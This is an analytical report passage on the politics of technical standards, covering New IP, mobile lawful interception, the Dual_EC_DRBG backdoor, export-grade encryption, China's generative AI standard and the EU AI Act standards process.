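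Wrana and colleagues conclude that the extra information in packets and the extra functions in routers generally make fine-grained surveillance and censorship easier, and that the designers did not prioritize resistance to either. But the SCION and NEBULA designs stop a hostile router from rewriting a packet's route, while New IP and the NSF-funded XIA have no comparable protection.

How much information a design gives the routers is a much better guide to its values than the country it came from. On the whole, the American designs are no harder for a police state to abuse than the Chinese ones. Engineers in any country who want the network to do more for its users usually have to give it more information about them.

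The American projects were university experiments, whereas Huawei took its design to the ITU, a UN agency whose standards, as Wright noted, poorer countries often adopt. Someone who distrusts Huawei could fairly point to this difference, but it comes from the choice of venue. If American diplomats had taken Named Data Networking to the ITU, the importing countries would have faced much the same risk.

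### Hardwired repression or a vendor's ambition?

Emily Taylor, a British specialist in internet governance, took the more pessimistic view that New IP would build repression into the network. The unprotected header supports this view, and so does the plan's political backing. The Chinese state owns the operators that backed Huawei, and Russia, which also filters the internet, supported the plan.

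Russia and China both want states to have more say over the internet. In the Russian Federation's *Proposal to Improve the Work of the Council Working Group* (2026), sent to the ITU's governing council in April, officials complained that "unchecked encryption" hinders national security. They wanted guidance for developers on designing protocols that "prevent misuse", and they called the ITU the best forum for discussing what states may and must do about internet security. In July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), added "digital sovereignty" to the older Chinese principle of cyber sovereignty, under which each state governs the internet within its own borders.

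The Russian paper is strong evidence of what a government would like protocols to do, but weaker evidence about New IP. It lists both New IP and QUIC as alternatives to the internet's present protocols. QUIC, an IETF protocol, makes censorship harder because it encrypts much of the control information that older protocols leave open to network operators. A government choosing protocols for their usefulness in repression would be unlikely to group the two together, so Russia's main interest may be in moving decisions to the ITU, whatever the protocol's design.

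That fits the reading of the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and of The China Story, a website run from the Australian National University. They saw the proposals as a product of Huawei's commercial ambition and an old quarrel between institutions. Huawei sells routers, and a new protocol would have created demand for new routers built to a design that Huawei knew better than anyone. The quarrel goes back to the 1980s, when telecoms authorities and official standards bodies promoted their own family of network protocols, known as OSI, which lost out to the protocols the internet uses now.

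The written objections from 2020 also support this reading, but only weakly. The IETF and ETNO argued about compatibility, cost and jurisdiction and did not mention repression. But engineers writing to a UN agency have good reason not to accuse one of its members of planning worldwide censorship, and a technical objection was more likely to succeed.

The commercial and censorship readings can both be true, because a company can want to sell routers that also happen to suit a censor. The evidence for the commercial motive is somewhat better, if only because New IP resembles what Western researchers were designing without censorship in mind.

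Whatever Huawei's motive, New IP has a design feature that favours a political outcome. Its open header, which routers can rewrite, makes it easier for whoever runs the routers to track and block people. It is much less clear that deployers would leave the feature on, because only the addresses are compulsory in a New IP packet and an operator could ignore contracts. No country has put the protocol into general use.

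Removing New IP would probably be expensive for a country that had adopted it. Sources disagree about how well it would work with the existing internet. Wrana and colleagues call it compatible with existing addresses because its header can hold them. The Internet Society says it is not backwards compatible because today's equipment would not understand the new kinds of address. If the Internet Society is right, a country that built its network around New IP could not easily go back. The same expense also counted against adopting it, as the European operators' objections show.

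No country has adopted New IP, so nobody can compare censorship in countries with and without it. China and Sweden use the same Internet Protocol, but China has some of the most extensive censorship in the world and Sweden has very little. Laws, and the equipment that governments add to the network, can evidently produce enormous differences without any change of protocol, though a protocol that made censorship easier might still have widened them. New IP passes one of the four tests and would probably pass another if it were adopted, but that is not enough to show that it would have exported censorship.

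### Facial recognition at the ITU

A second set of Chinese proposals explicitly covered surveillance. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, based on leaked documents, that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. The uses described in the drafts included police checks on people in public places, employee attendance records, and arrests of passers-by whose faces matched a blacklist.

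The clearest case of adoption from this group is the street-light standard, which includes video monitoring as an option. A standard that put police blacklists among its main uses could influence what cities buy, though it would not oblige any of them to buy cameras. An official in a poorer country writing a tender for a "smart city" may copy the list of functions from an ITU document, which would give an advantage to suppliers that already offer all of them.

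These proposals are much more clearly connected to politics than New IP. Matching faces in a crowd against a police list extends a state's ability to identify people, which is a political outcome. The rest of the case is weaker. A city that buys facial recognition generally wants it, and a city that doesn't want it can leave it out, so the standard does little to push anyone who is undecided. It also doesn't create much lock-in, because a camera that ignores a list of recommended uses still works.

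Police in democracies also use the technology. South Wales Police scanned crowds for people on a watchlist, using Japanese software that did what the Chinese drafts described. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. No technical standard could have provided that independent check.

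The drafts might have had more influence in a country without such courts, where a UN agency's name could have made blacklist matching look like a normal part of a modern city. But that influence would have come from the ITU's prestige, and a government that wanted the cameras for this purpose hardly needed its encouragement.

### The Doha conference

The question of who should design the internet came up again after New IP, at the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The conference, held every four years, sets the agency's priorities, and only governments can vote.

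Three months earlier, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) set out the likely disputes. The Internet Society opposed any "alternative network models" that would give the ITU control of routing and addresses. It also opposed rules that would make companies pay to have their traffic delivered, because it expected such rules to raise costs for small operators and hurt users in developing countries. It was a party to these disputes and the organisational home of the IETF, so it had an institutional interest in keeping the ITU's role small.

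It also opposed reopening the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border telecoms services. Governments last renegotiated the treaty in 2012 and split over provisions related to the internet. According to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*, a group of African countries filed an amendment on 7 November to Resolution 146, which governs how the ITU reviews the treaty. An expert group had already completed one review. Some governments wanted new negotiations, while others wanted to end the reviews.

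The African amendment does not look like part of a campaign to remake the agency. In March, the region's governments had asked to leave the ITU's constitution unchanged because they considered it stable enough, according to the African Telecommunication Union's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). Russia's ideas for the ITU's working group on internet policy had made little progress by then. The group had only taken note of them, according to the RCC, an organisation of telecoms authorities from former Soviet states.

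CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported on 28 November that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, its formal record of decisions. Governments agreed to cooperate on protecting submarine cables and satellite networks, make internet access more affordable and support AI standards for security and interoperability. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) gives a longer list of priorities, including child safety online, radio spectrum for lunar exploration, and "smart" cities and villages that use AI. None of these priorities concerns who runs the internet or designs its protocols.

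The public can't yet tell whether governments gave the ITU a larger role in running the internet. The agency's closing announcement doesn't cover how delegates settled the proposals on internet governance, and only authorised users can open the provisional Final Acts, which it posted on 27 November.

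## Whose surveillance is written into 5G and encryption standards?

Modern mobile networks already contain the kind of surveillance tool that opponents of New IP feared Huawei would build into a technical standard, and China's government had little to do with it. For about 25 years, police forces and interior ministries, mostly European or North American, have helped specify how phone companies copy customers' calls and messages for the authorities.

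### How a wiretap gets into a phone standard

The telecoms industry calls these functions lawful interception, and they originate in national law. In 1994 the US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires phone companies to be able to tap their customers. EU governments agreed on a list of police requirements in January 1995, and ETSI (2026), the European telecoms standards body, still cites that resolution to support its interception work. Companies with this duty will only buy equipment that lets them comply.

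Manufacturers don't want to build a different wiretap for every country, so the mobile standards body 3GPP has a subgroup, SA3-LI, that drafts a common one. Niels ten Oever, who studies telecoms standards at the University of Amsterdam, found in *5G and the notion of network ideology* (2021) that the subgroup has been working almost since 3GPP began.

*Lawful Interception in mobile networks*, which Rizzo wrote for 3GPP in 2022, explains how a tap works. The police, or in some countries a court, send the phone company a warrant. The company enters the target into an administration function, which instructs "points of interception" inside the network to copy that person's traffic. Other equipment then sends the copies to the police, with the content of a call delivered separately from information about it, such as who called whom. Ten Oever found that in 5G the police can reach nearly every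 layer of the network through a standard interface, including the parts that track where a phone is and carry its text messages.

National law determines which of these functions an operator must use. 3GPP defines a warrant very broadly, including an "intercept request" as well as a court order, so the standard works equally well whether or not a judge has approved the interception.

Some requirements leave operators much less choice. *TS 33.126 cleanup and supplementation* (2024), a draft revision of 3GPP's interception requirements, requires interception to be "undetectable by any party not explicitly authorized to have knowledge of it". It also requires operators to be able to get the permanent identifier of every visiting foreign phone from its home operator, regardless of privacy measures. 5G enforces this with cryptography. The phone and the visited network both use the identifier to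 derive the keys that protect the connection, so the connection fails if the home operator supplies a false one. A German journalist whose phone connects to 5G abroad therefore reveals a permanent identifier to the local operator, even if the German operator distrusts that country's police.

The 3GPP design does contain one safeguard, which is that the police have to go through the phone company. In Russia's SORM system, by contrast, the security services have their own remote link into operators' networks and don't have to show the operator a warrant. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights called such a system "particularly prone to abuse". But the 3GPP safeguard is useful only if the phone company can refuse. Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German manufacturer, supplied interception functions to an Iranian mobile network in 2008. When critics attacked it after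 Iran's crackdown on protesters the next year, it replied that it had provided a standard capability for monitoring local calls.

### Who comes to the meetings

Christoph Becker, ten Oever and Riccardo Nanni examined the subgroup's work in *Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G amid US–China competition* (2024). They used software to download and search 3GPP's public records, and found that European governments and the US government take part in writing the interception standards while the Chinese government does not. The US–China rivalry over 5G was missing from this part of the standard. In an earlier presentation, *The standardisation of lawful interception technologies in the 3GPP* (2022), they said that all the global equipment makers, including Huawei, build what these governments and their consultants specify.

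For a related study, ten Oever and Becker collected 71,380 emails from 3GPP's security group and 7,027 from the interception subgroup, along with 525 meeting reports. Individual documents fit the general finding. The 3GPP (2007) draft report of a New Orleans meeting names a UK Home Office official as secretary, and a 3GPP (2019) list includes Germany's federal police and domestic intelligence service. An older 3GPP interception standard has a binding annex for the United States. German police bodies and the Swiss telecoms regulator submitted the 2024 draft.

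Becker and his co-authors argued that China's absence fuels distrust of 5G and that including it in the work could build trust. But its absence is little evidence of restraint, because state-owned companies run China's mobile networks and Beijing can arrange domestic taps without persuading an international committee. Inviting more governments to write interception requirements might also lead to more interception. The researchers' other proposal, a larger role for civil society groups, would address that risk more directly.

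The police don't always get what they want from 3GPP. It was adding privacy protections to 5G that they disliked while one of its own subgroups was specifying their wiretaps. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that 5G would encrypt the identifiers that officers use to find phones, and would help phones detect the fake masts that police set up to collect those identifiers. In 2019 the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator complained that companies' votes in 3GPP "far outweigh" those of law enforcement, according to internal papers described in *A world without wiretapping*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Europol and the coordinator both wanted more police officers in the subgroup.

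### Flaws that stayed open

Weaknesses left unrepaired in standards can also help eavesdroppers. *Infrastructural Insecurity* (ten Oever and Becker, 2023) traces 3GPP's response to three of them. SS7, the system that phone networks use to exchange calls and texts, let outsiders intercept messages and locate phones. Older phones sent their permanent identifiers unencrypted, which made the fake masts possible. 3GPP took a long time to respond to both. The third weakness was a lack of "forward secrecy", and companies rejected the repair.

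Every SIM card holds a secret key, and the phone company keeps a copy. The phone and the network use that key to derive a temporary one for each session. Anyone who has recorded the encrypted traffic and steals the SIM's key can derive the same temporary keys and read old conversations. With forward secrecy, the phone and the network each generate a random number for the session, exchange values calculated from those numbers, and then delete the numbers, so a thief with the SIM's key could no longer read the recordings.

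In 2015 The Intercept reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ had broken into Gemalto, a leading SIM maker, to steal encryption keys in bulk. The report drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. Gemalto accepted that an attack had probably taken place but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys.

In 2019, 3GPP's security group considered a proposal to add forward secrecy to 5G's main login procedure. Companies from France, Britain and the United States objected, while Swedish, Finnish, Chinese, German and other American companies supported it. Preuß Mattsson (2022) wrote in *5G Security Update* that "No technical reasons were given" for the objections. He was an engineer at Ericsson, which was developing its own forward-secrecy method, so he was hardly neutral.

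Ten Oever and Becker argue that the outcome reflected the interests of the intelligence services that had exploited the weakness. Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven, since American companies were on both sides and an operator might also object to the expense of changing its systems. Still, Chinese companies favoured the version that would have made mass surveillance harder and companies from three democracies opposed it, which is the reverse of what we would expect if a product's values matched those of its maker's country.

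*A mobile phone tower in the countryside* (PITG, 2025), a summary of this research, adds that evidence of China deliberately introducing weaknesses into 5G "remains elusive", although several governments have restricted Huawei equipment for fear of such weaknesses. The IETF published the forward-secrecy method in 2025, but publication doesn't oblige phone companies to adopt it.

### When somebody else uses the tap

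The best-documented abuse of a built-in tap took place on Vodafone's Greek network, which used Ericsson switches that included interception functions. In 2004 intruders planted a program that secretly turned these functions on, and until early 2005 they listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had never put the tap into service or bought the software to operate and audit it, so it lacked the records that would have revealed the misuse. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

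Twenty years later, Chinese hackers whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon broke into the networks of American phone companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that they might have reached the systems that AT&T, Verizon and Lumen used for court-ordered wiretaps. In November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine affected companies. Beijing denied involvement.

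PITG's summary says the access mechanisms were reportedly "being exploited" in these attacks, which goes a little further than the official statement. The intruders appear to have got in mainly through known flaws in network equipment and stolen passwords. No public evidence shows that they ran their own taps through the interception system, as the intruders in Athens did. But the law that made phone companies tappable also made them collect the FBI's targets in one place. A list of those targets is valuable in itself to a foreign spy service, because it can reveal which of its agents the FBI has found.

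American officials responded by advising people to use encrypted messaging apps, which the FBI had criticised for years. In January 2025 the telecoms regulator ruled that CALEA also required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November, under new leadership.

3GPP has continued its work on interception standards. By January, its *Study on Lawful Interception for 6G* (2026) was in draft, as was a specification for checking the security of interception systems (3GPP, 2026). The possible solutions in a third draft, also a study (3GPP, 2026), include an interception point that decrypts traffic and a way to intercept end-to-end protected communication between two devices.

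### The fight over polar codes

A dispute over error correction has received more popular attention than any of this. Radio signals pick up errors on the way, so a phone sends extra bits that let the receiver repair the message, a technique called channel coding. In 2016, 3GPP had to choose between competing methods for 5G. Qualcomm and Samsung were among the supporters of low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which came from Robert Gallager's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960. Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Ankara, invented and published in 2009.

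At meetings that October and November, 3GPP chose LDPC codes to protect users' data and polar codes to protect the short control messages that coordinate a phone with the mast. In 2018 Chinese internet users accused Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, of betraying the country by not backing Huawei's preferred code in one of the votes. Lenovo's founder published a letter defending the company, and Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for its support.

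Companies could earn a great deal from 5G standards. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) describes 3GPP's work as "contribution-driven", and a company whose patented method enters the standard can charge everyone who builds to it. Huawei announced in 2021 that it would charge at most $2.50 per 5G phone. According to ten Oever, Huawei held the most 5G patents, followed by Samsung, ZTE and LG, with Qualcomm, the leading American company, behind Nokia and Ericsson. He saw American alarm about Huawei mainly as a reaction to losing this competitive edge.

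No political value was at stake, however. Both methods repair damaged bits, and neither makes a call easier to tap, trace or block. A Chinese company gained royalties, but this gave the Chinese state no new power over anyone who used a polar code. Counting patents or proposals can therefore be a misleading way to measure political influence.

### A random number generator with a possible master key

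Encryption depends on random numbers, since an eavesdropper who can predict them can usually work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four recommended ways of generating them. One, called Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

It uses points on an elliptic curve, where any two points can be added to get a third. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can do this quickly but cannot feasibly undo it, so someone who knows the points *Q* and *s × Q* can't find *s*.

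The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s*. In each round it publishes most of the first coordinate of *s × Q* as its "random" output, and takes the first coordinate of *s × P* as its next secret.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P = d × Q*. An eavesdropper who knows *d* and sees an output can try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits to recover the point *s × Q*, and then multiply it by *d*:

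*d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P*

The first coordinate of that point is the generator's next secret. The eavesdropper can check the guess against the next output and then predict everything that follows. Without *d*, the eavesdropper has no practical way to do this from the outputs.

Such a *d* exists for any two points of this kind, so nobody can tell from *P* and *Q* alone whether anyone knows it. The designers could have removed the doubt by deriving *Q* from a public text with a method anyone could repeat. They didn't explain how they chose *Q*. Users could in principle generate their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to obtain US government certification.

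Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the problem at a conference in August 2007, but the standard stayed in place for six more years. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that, according to a document from Snowden's collection, the NSA had become the "sole editor" of a standard, evidently this one. Within days NIST advised against using the generator. It removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015. Nobody has published *d*, so the proof is incomplete, but the memo, the unexplained constant and the agency's persistence after 2007 make a deliberate back door by far the most likely explanation.

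The generator was much slower than the alternatives, so few people would have chosen it, and it spread mainly as a default. The security company RSA made it the default in a toolkit that other firms built into their products. In December 2013 Reuters reported that RSA had done so under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the web uses, a bug had stopped the generator from working at all, and no user had complained.

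Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used the generator in its NetScreen firewalls with its own *Q*. In 2012 somebody broke into Juniper's software and replaced that *Q* with a different one. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway then showed that whoever chose the new *Q* could have read the encrypted connections that passed through the firewalls. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had linked the break-in to a hacking group working for China. If that is right, a group working for China took over a backdoor that the NSA had designed.

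### Encryption that was weak by law

In the 1990s the US government openly weakened the encryption that companies could export. It treated strong encryption as a munition, and generally allowed companies to export software only if its secret keys had no more than 40 bits and the longer keys used to set up a connection had no more than 512. American agencies could then break foreigners' encryption while Americans used stronger versions at home.

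Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced two editions, one of them for export. Its SSL protocol, the forerunner of today's web encryption standard, TLS, included weak "export" modes so that each edition could connect to the other's servers. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the export edition in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations and two larger computers.

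Foreigners had some ways to get stronger encryption. A free Australian program called Fortify upgraded exported copies of Netscape to full strength. To escape the American design, South Korea developed its own cipher and had banks deliver it through a plug-in for Microsoft's Internet Explorer. This tied Korean online banking to that browser for many years, an unusually clear case of lock-in.

The US government largely lifted the restrictions in January 2000, and in 2006 the IETF forbade the export modes in a new version of TLS. But servers kept supporting older versions, and few administrators removed modes that seemed harmless.

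In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had never asked for it. Breaking such a key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. University of Michigan scans found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply one at the time. The NSA's public website was among those affected.

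In May a related attack, Logjam, exploited export modes in another method of agreeing on keys, and 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers shared the same 512-bit number, so after a week of calculation in advance, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Browser makers then stopped accepting the short keys, and OpenSSL dropped export modes from its default list. But in March 2016 an attack called DROWN, which relied on export ciphers in a still older version of SSL, threatened a third of all secure web servers.

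Nobody has shown publicly how often spies or criminals used these weaknesses. Researchers could measure only how many connections an attacker could have opened, and they found a great many 15 years after the policy had ended. By then, most of the people running the servers had long forgotten why the modes existed.

### The engineers who refused

Unlike 3GPP, which faced the same demand, the IETF decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote standards. In 1999, as phone calls began to move onto the internet, its members debated whether to design protocols that would help companies comply with laws such as CALEA. Their leadership published the decision in May 2000 as RFC 2804, part of the IETF's "Request for Comments" document series.

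The IETF's reasons for refusing to build wiretapping into its protocols were mostly practical. Laws differ between countries, and one protocol can't satisfy all of them. A tap also makes a system more complicated and therefore less secure, even when nobody uses it, as the Greek case soon confirmed. The IETF explicitly declined to take a position on whether wiretapping was morally wrong. It also asked anyone who designed wiretapping functions to publish them so that others could look for flaws. In 2004 engineers at Cisco, the largest maker of internet routers, published such a design. They included Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it made its decision. The refusal kept taps out of the IETF's protocols, but other bodies and companies added them outside those protocols.

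After Snowden's disclosures, the IETF went further. In RFC 7258, published in May 2014, Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig described mass monitoring as "a technical attack" that protocol designers should counter where possible. Because they meant "attack" technically, the term covered any government or company that collected data on that scale, whatever its motives.

The new policy affected TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018. This version dropped an older way of agreeing keys that lacked forward secrecy. Representatives of American banks had asked the IETF to keep it because the banks used it to inspect traffic inside their own data centres, but the IETF declined. ETSI then published a variant for companies that wanted to keep decrypting their traffic.

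Preuß Mattsson still thought TLS 1.3 fell short because one of its recommended modes, for connections that start from an already shared key, has no forward secrecy. 3GPP designs wiretaps and the IETF refuses to, yet 3GPP had been stricter on this point. It had banned such modes when it used the previous version of TLS, but allowed them in TLS 1.3 because the IETF recommended them. Commercial interests also favored privacy. Google developed QUIC, and ten Oever notes that hiding data from network operators strengthens the large content companies that can still see it.

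### Same laws, different design

Applied to these designs, the four tests give very different results.

| Design | Favours a political outcome | Deployers leave it on | Costly to remove | Outcomes differ with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception in mobile networks | Yes, state access | Yes, where law requires it | Yes, mainly because of the law | Not shown |
| 5G login without forward secrecy | Yes, access for well-resourced spies | Yes, public networks had no approved alternative in 2022 | Yes, phones and networks must change together | Not shown |
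| Polar and LDPC codes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Yes, access for whoever knows *d* | Only where it was the default | No | Yes |
| Export-grade encryption | Yes, access for eavesdroppers | Yes, on many servers until 2015 | Little for one server, much more for South Korea | Yes, in what an attacker could read |
| The IETF's web encryption | Yes, limits on surveillance | Yes | Yes, a site would lose visitors | Yes |

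Lawful interception is the hardest case to judge. Governments tapped phones long before 3GPP existed, and Russia built a more intrusive system, so a country that rejected the standard would probably still tap phones. Most of the standard's functions make state access cheaper and more uniform, while national law determines how much access there is. The roaming rule is a better candidate for an embedded value because it applies to travellers whatever their home country's law, and an operator that dropped it would cut its customers off from 5G abroad.

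Dual_EC_DRBG provides a clean comparison. After the 2012 break-in, Juniper's customers had the same firewalls and lived under the same laws as before, but one constant in the generator had changed, and that changed who could read their traffic. The generator fails the third test, though, because the fault was easy to remove once people knew about it.

Web encryption passes all four, and the best evidence comes from Wikipedia. Until 2015 a government could see which article a visitor had requested and block only the ones it disliked. Iran had blocked hundreds of Persian-language articles this way. That June Wikipedia began to encrypt all its traffic, which hid the names of the articles, so governments had to block the whole site or none of it. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found in 2017 that Wikipedia was censored less overall after the change. The readers and the laws had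 not changed much in so short a time.

The same design had a different effect in China, where the authorities blocked the whole Chinese-language edition of Wikipedia in 2015 and every other edition in 2019. In 2020 they also began to block connections that used a new extension of TLS 1.3 to hide the name of the website. Encryption meant that censors could not block forbidden pages without losing useful ones too, a loss that China's government accepted for Wikipedia and Iran's did not.

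## Which political values do AI standards contain, and do they bind anyone?

Standards for networks and encryption affect politics indirectly, through what they let a government see or block. Some AI standards do so openly, because the people who write them must decide what a chatbot may say about a government, or when a computer treats people unfairly. Solow-Niederman's *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (2023) examined cases from the European Union, China and the United States and concluded that standards are "neither objective nor neutral". People write them inside particular institutions, under political and commercial pressure, and choose between values.

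Much of the appeal of AI standards is that they seem to offer a single best method, which any country can adopt without a political fight. Solow-Niederman argued that a standard may lose this usefulness once people see whose choices it contains. A government that wants to spread its values will therefore struggle to persuade other countries to adopt a standard that closely fits its own society, while a standard that dozens of countries can accept will probably contain few values that any of them dispute.

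### China's test for chatbots

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is closely fitted to the country's political system. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), lists 31 risks that training data and chatbot answers may contain.

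Most of the 31 items would be unremarkable in a European document. Nine concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or ethnicity, and others cover defamation, privacy and stolen trade secrets. The first eight are listed as violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, "harming the national image", and undermining national unity and social stability, as well as terrorism and pornography. An accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 could easily count as harming the national image.

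Companies then have to turn this list into tests, and the standard's appendix gives the numbers.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
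| Questions it must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it must not refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The company keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight political risks, and updates it weekly.

The last row of the table matters most because it means a model that dodged every political question would fail. The questions that a model must not refuse have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to talk about the Chinese system while avoiding anything on the forbidden list, which leaves it with approved or harmless things to say.

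The 90% pass rate applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a company can't pass by putting a filter in front of an unaltered model. It has to clean the training data or train the model further, which puts the political preference in the model's own parameters.

Companies must also detect forbidden questions and suspend users who keep asking them. A model that runs on a person's own phone or computer must keep safety logs that the company can collect when the device is online or that someone can export from the device. Other clauses protect users. Companies need people's consent before training on their personal information, and they must let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, for example in no more than four clicks.

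The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, so companies are not formally required to follow it. But a 2023 regulation requires any public chatbot that could shape opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities, and the standard exists partly to support that filing. The regulator had accepted filings for 346 services by the end of March 2025. A company could try to prove its chatbot's safety another way, but few would risk a launch by relying on that.

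It is less certain how strictly the authorities apply the numbers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubted that the authorities could enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. The standard's drafters include Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the industry could probably already reach the pass marks.

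The 2023 regulation covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company that sells a chatbot in Brazil does not have to test the chatbot's answers there for the regulator.

### How Europe turns a right into a clause

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, welfare, policing and border control. Their makers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Act is vague about how and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. No other harmonised standards for EU products have had to cover fundamental rights, according to an analysis by the European Commission's research centre that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites. An AI system's effect on equality is much harder to measure than the lead in a toy's paint.

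Suppose a city uses AI to flag benefit claims for a fraud investigation, and that two groups of residents each make 1,000 claims.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 50 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Honest claims flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Chance that an honest claim is flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a flagged claim is honest | 53% | 70% |

The system catches 80% of the fraud in both groups, and an honest person runs the same 10% risk of investigation in either, so by that measure it is fair. But 70% of the people it accuses in group B are innocent, compared with 53% in group A, so by another reasonable measure it is biased against group B. Better programming can't remove the conflict. As long as the groups' fraud rates differ and the system makes mistakes, catching the same share of fraud and giving honest people the same risk of investigation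 in both groups will leave different shares of innocent people among the accused.

A standard could settle the matter by naming one measure and a limit, but that would be a political decision about who is harmed by mistakes, and European committees usually avoid such decisions. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) expects the accuracy standard to describe a procedure and leave the difficult choices to the maker, and in the end to the agencies that enforce the law. An auditor could then check that the city's supplier chose a measure, gave a reason and tested for it, but would have no figure to judge the choice against.

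*Standardised bias?* points out that Europe should find it easier than the world as a whole to agree on values for AI standards, because its committees can start from rights that EU law already recognises and don't need agreement from every country. But fairness means different things in a hospital and a bank, so a useful set of standards would have to be very long. The Commission's research centre has instead asked for a small number of broad requirements that apply across sectors and are also concrete enough to verify, according to the summary of its report in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025). A committee will struggle to write requirements for something like discrimination that are both broad and verifiable.

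The Act is far more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition by police cameras. The system must log the time of each use, the database it searched, the image that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police from that rule. Of everything in the European texts, the logging requirement comes closest to a democratic value in the narrow sense, because a court could use the logs to find out whom the police looked for and why. Elected legislators put that value into the law, and the committee is drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight to give it a usable format.

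The committee, JTC 21, belongs to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and its members join through national standards organisations. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found it heavily skewed towards the technology industry, with more than half its 143 members working for companies or consultancies. Some imbalance is hard to avoid because companies employ most of the people who know how AI products work, but these people are also deciding how to prevent their own products from violating rights. Mueller (2025) thinks government support and carefully designed institutions can keep this kind of capture in check. JTC 21 has set up a task group to bring in other interests, according to a presentation to the Council of the EU, but this has not settled the complaints. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission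 for more openness about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The work is also very late, and the Commission has moved its deadline from April 2025 to August 2026. To save time, the two bodies let committees skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier round of national comments went well. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), committees defer comments from that round to the next edition.

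EN 18286, the standard on quality management, has got furthest. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It requires a company to list every legal requirement that applies to its AI system and choose a way of meeting each one. This is a sensible procedure, but it contains hardly any values of its own. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the standard on managing risks to fundamental rights was only a draft out for comment in May. The cybersecurity standard has a publication date of January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

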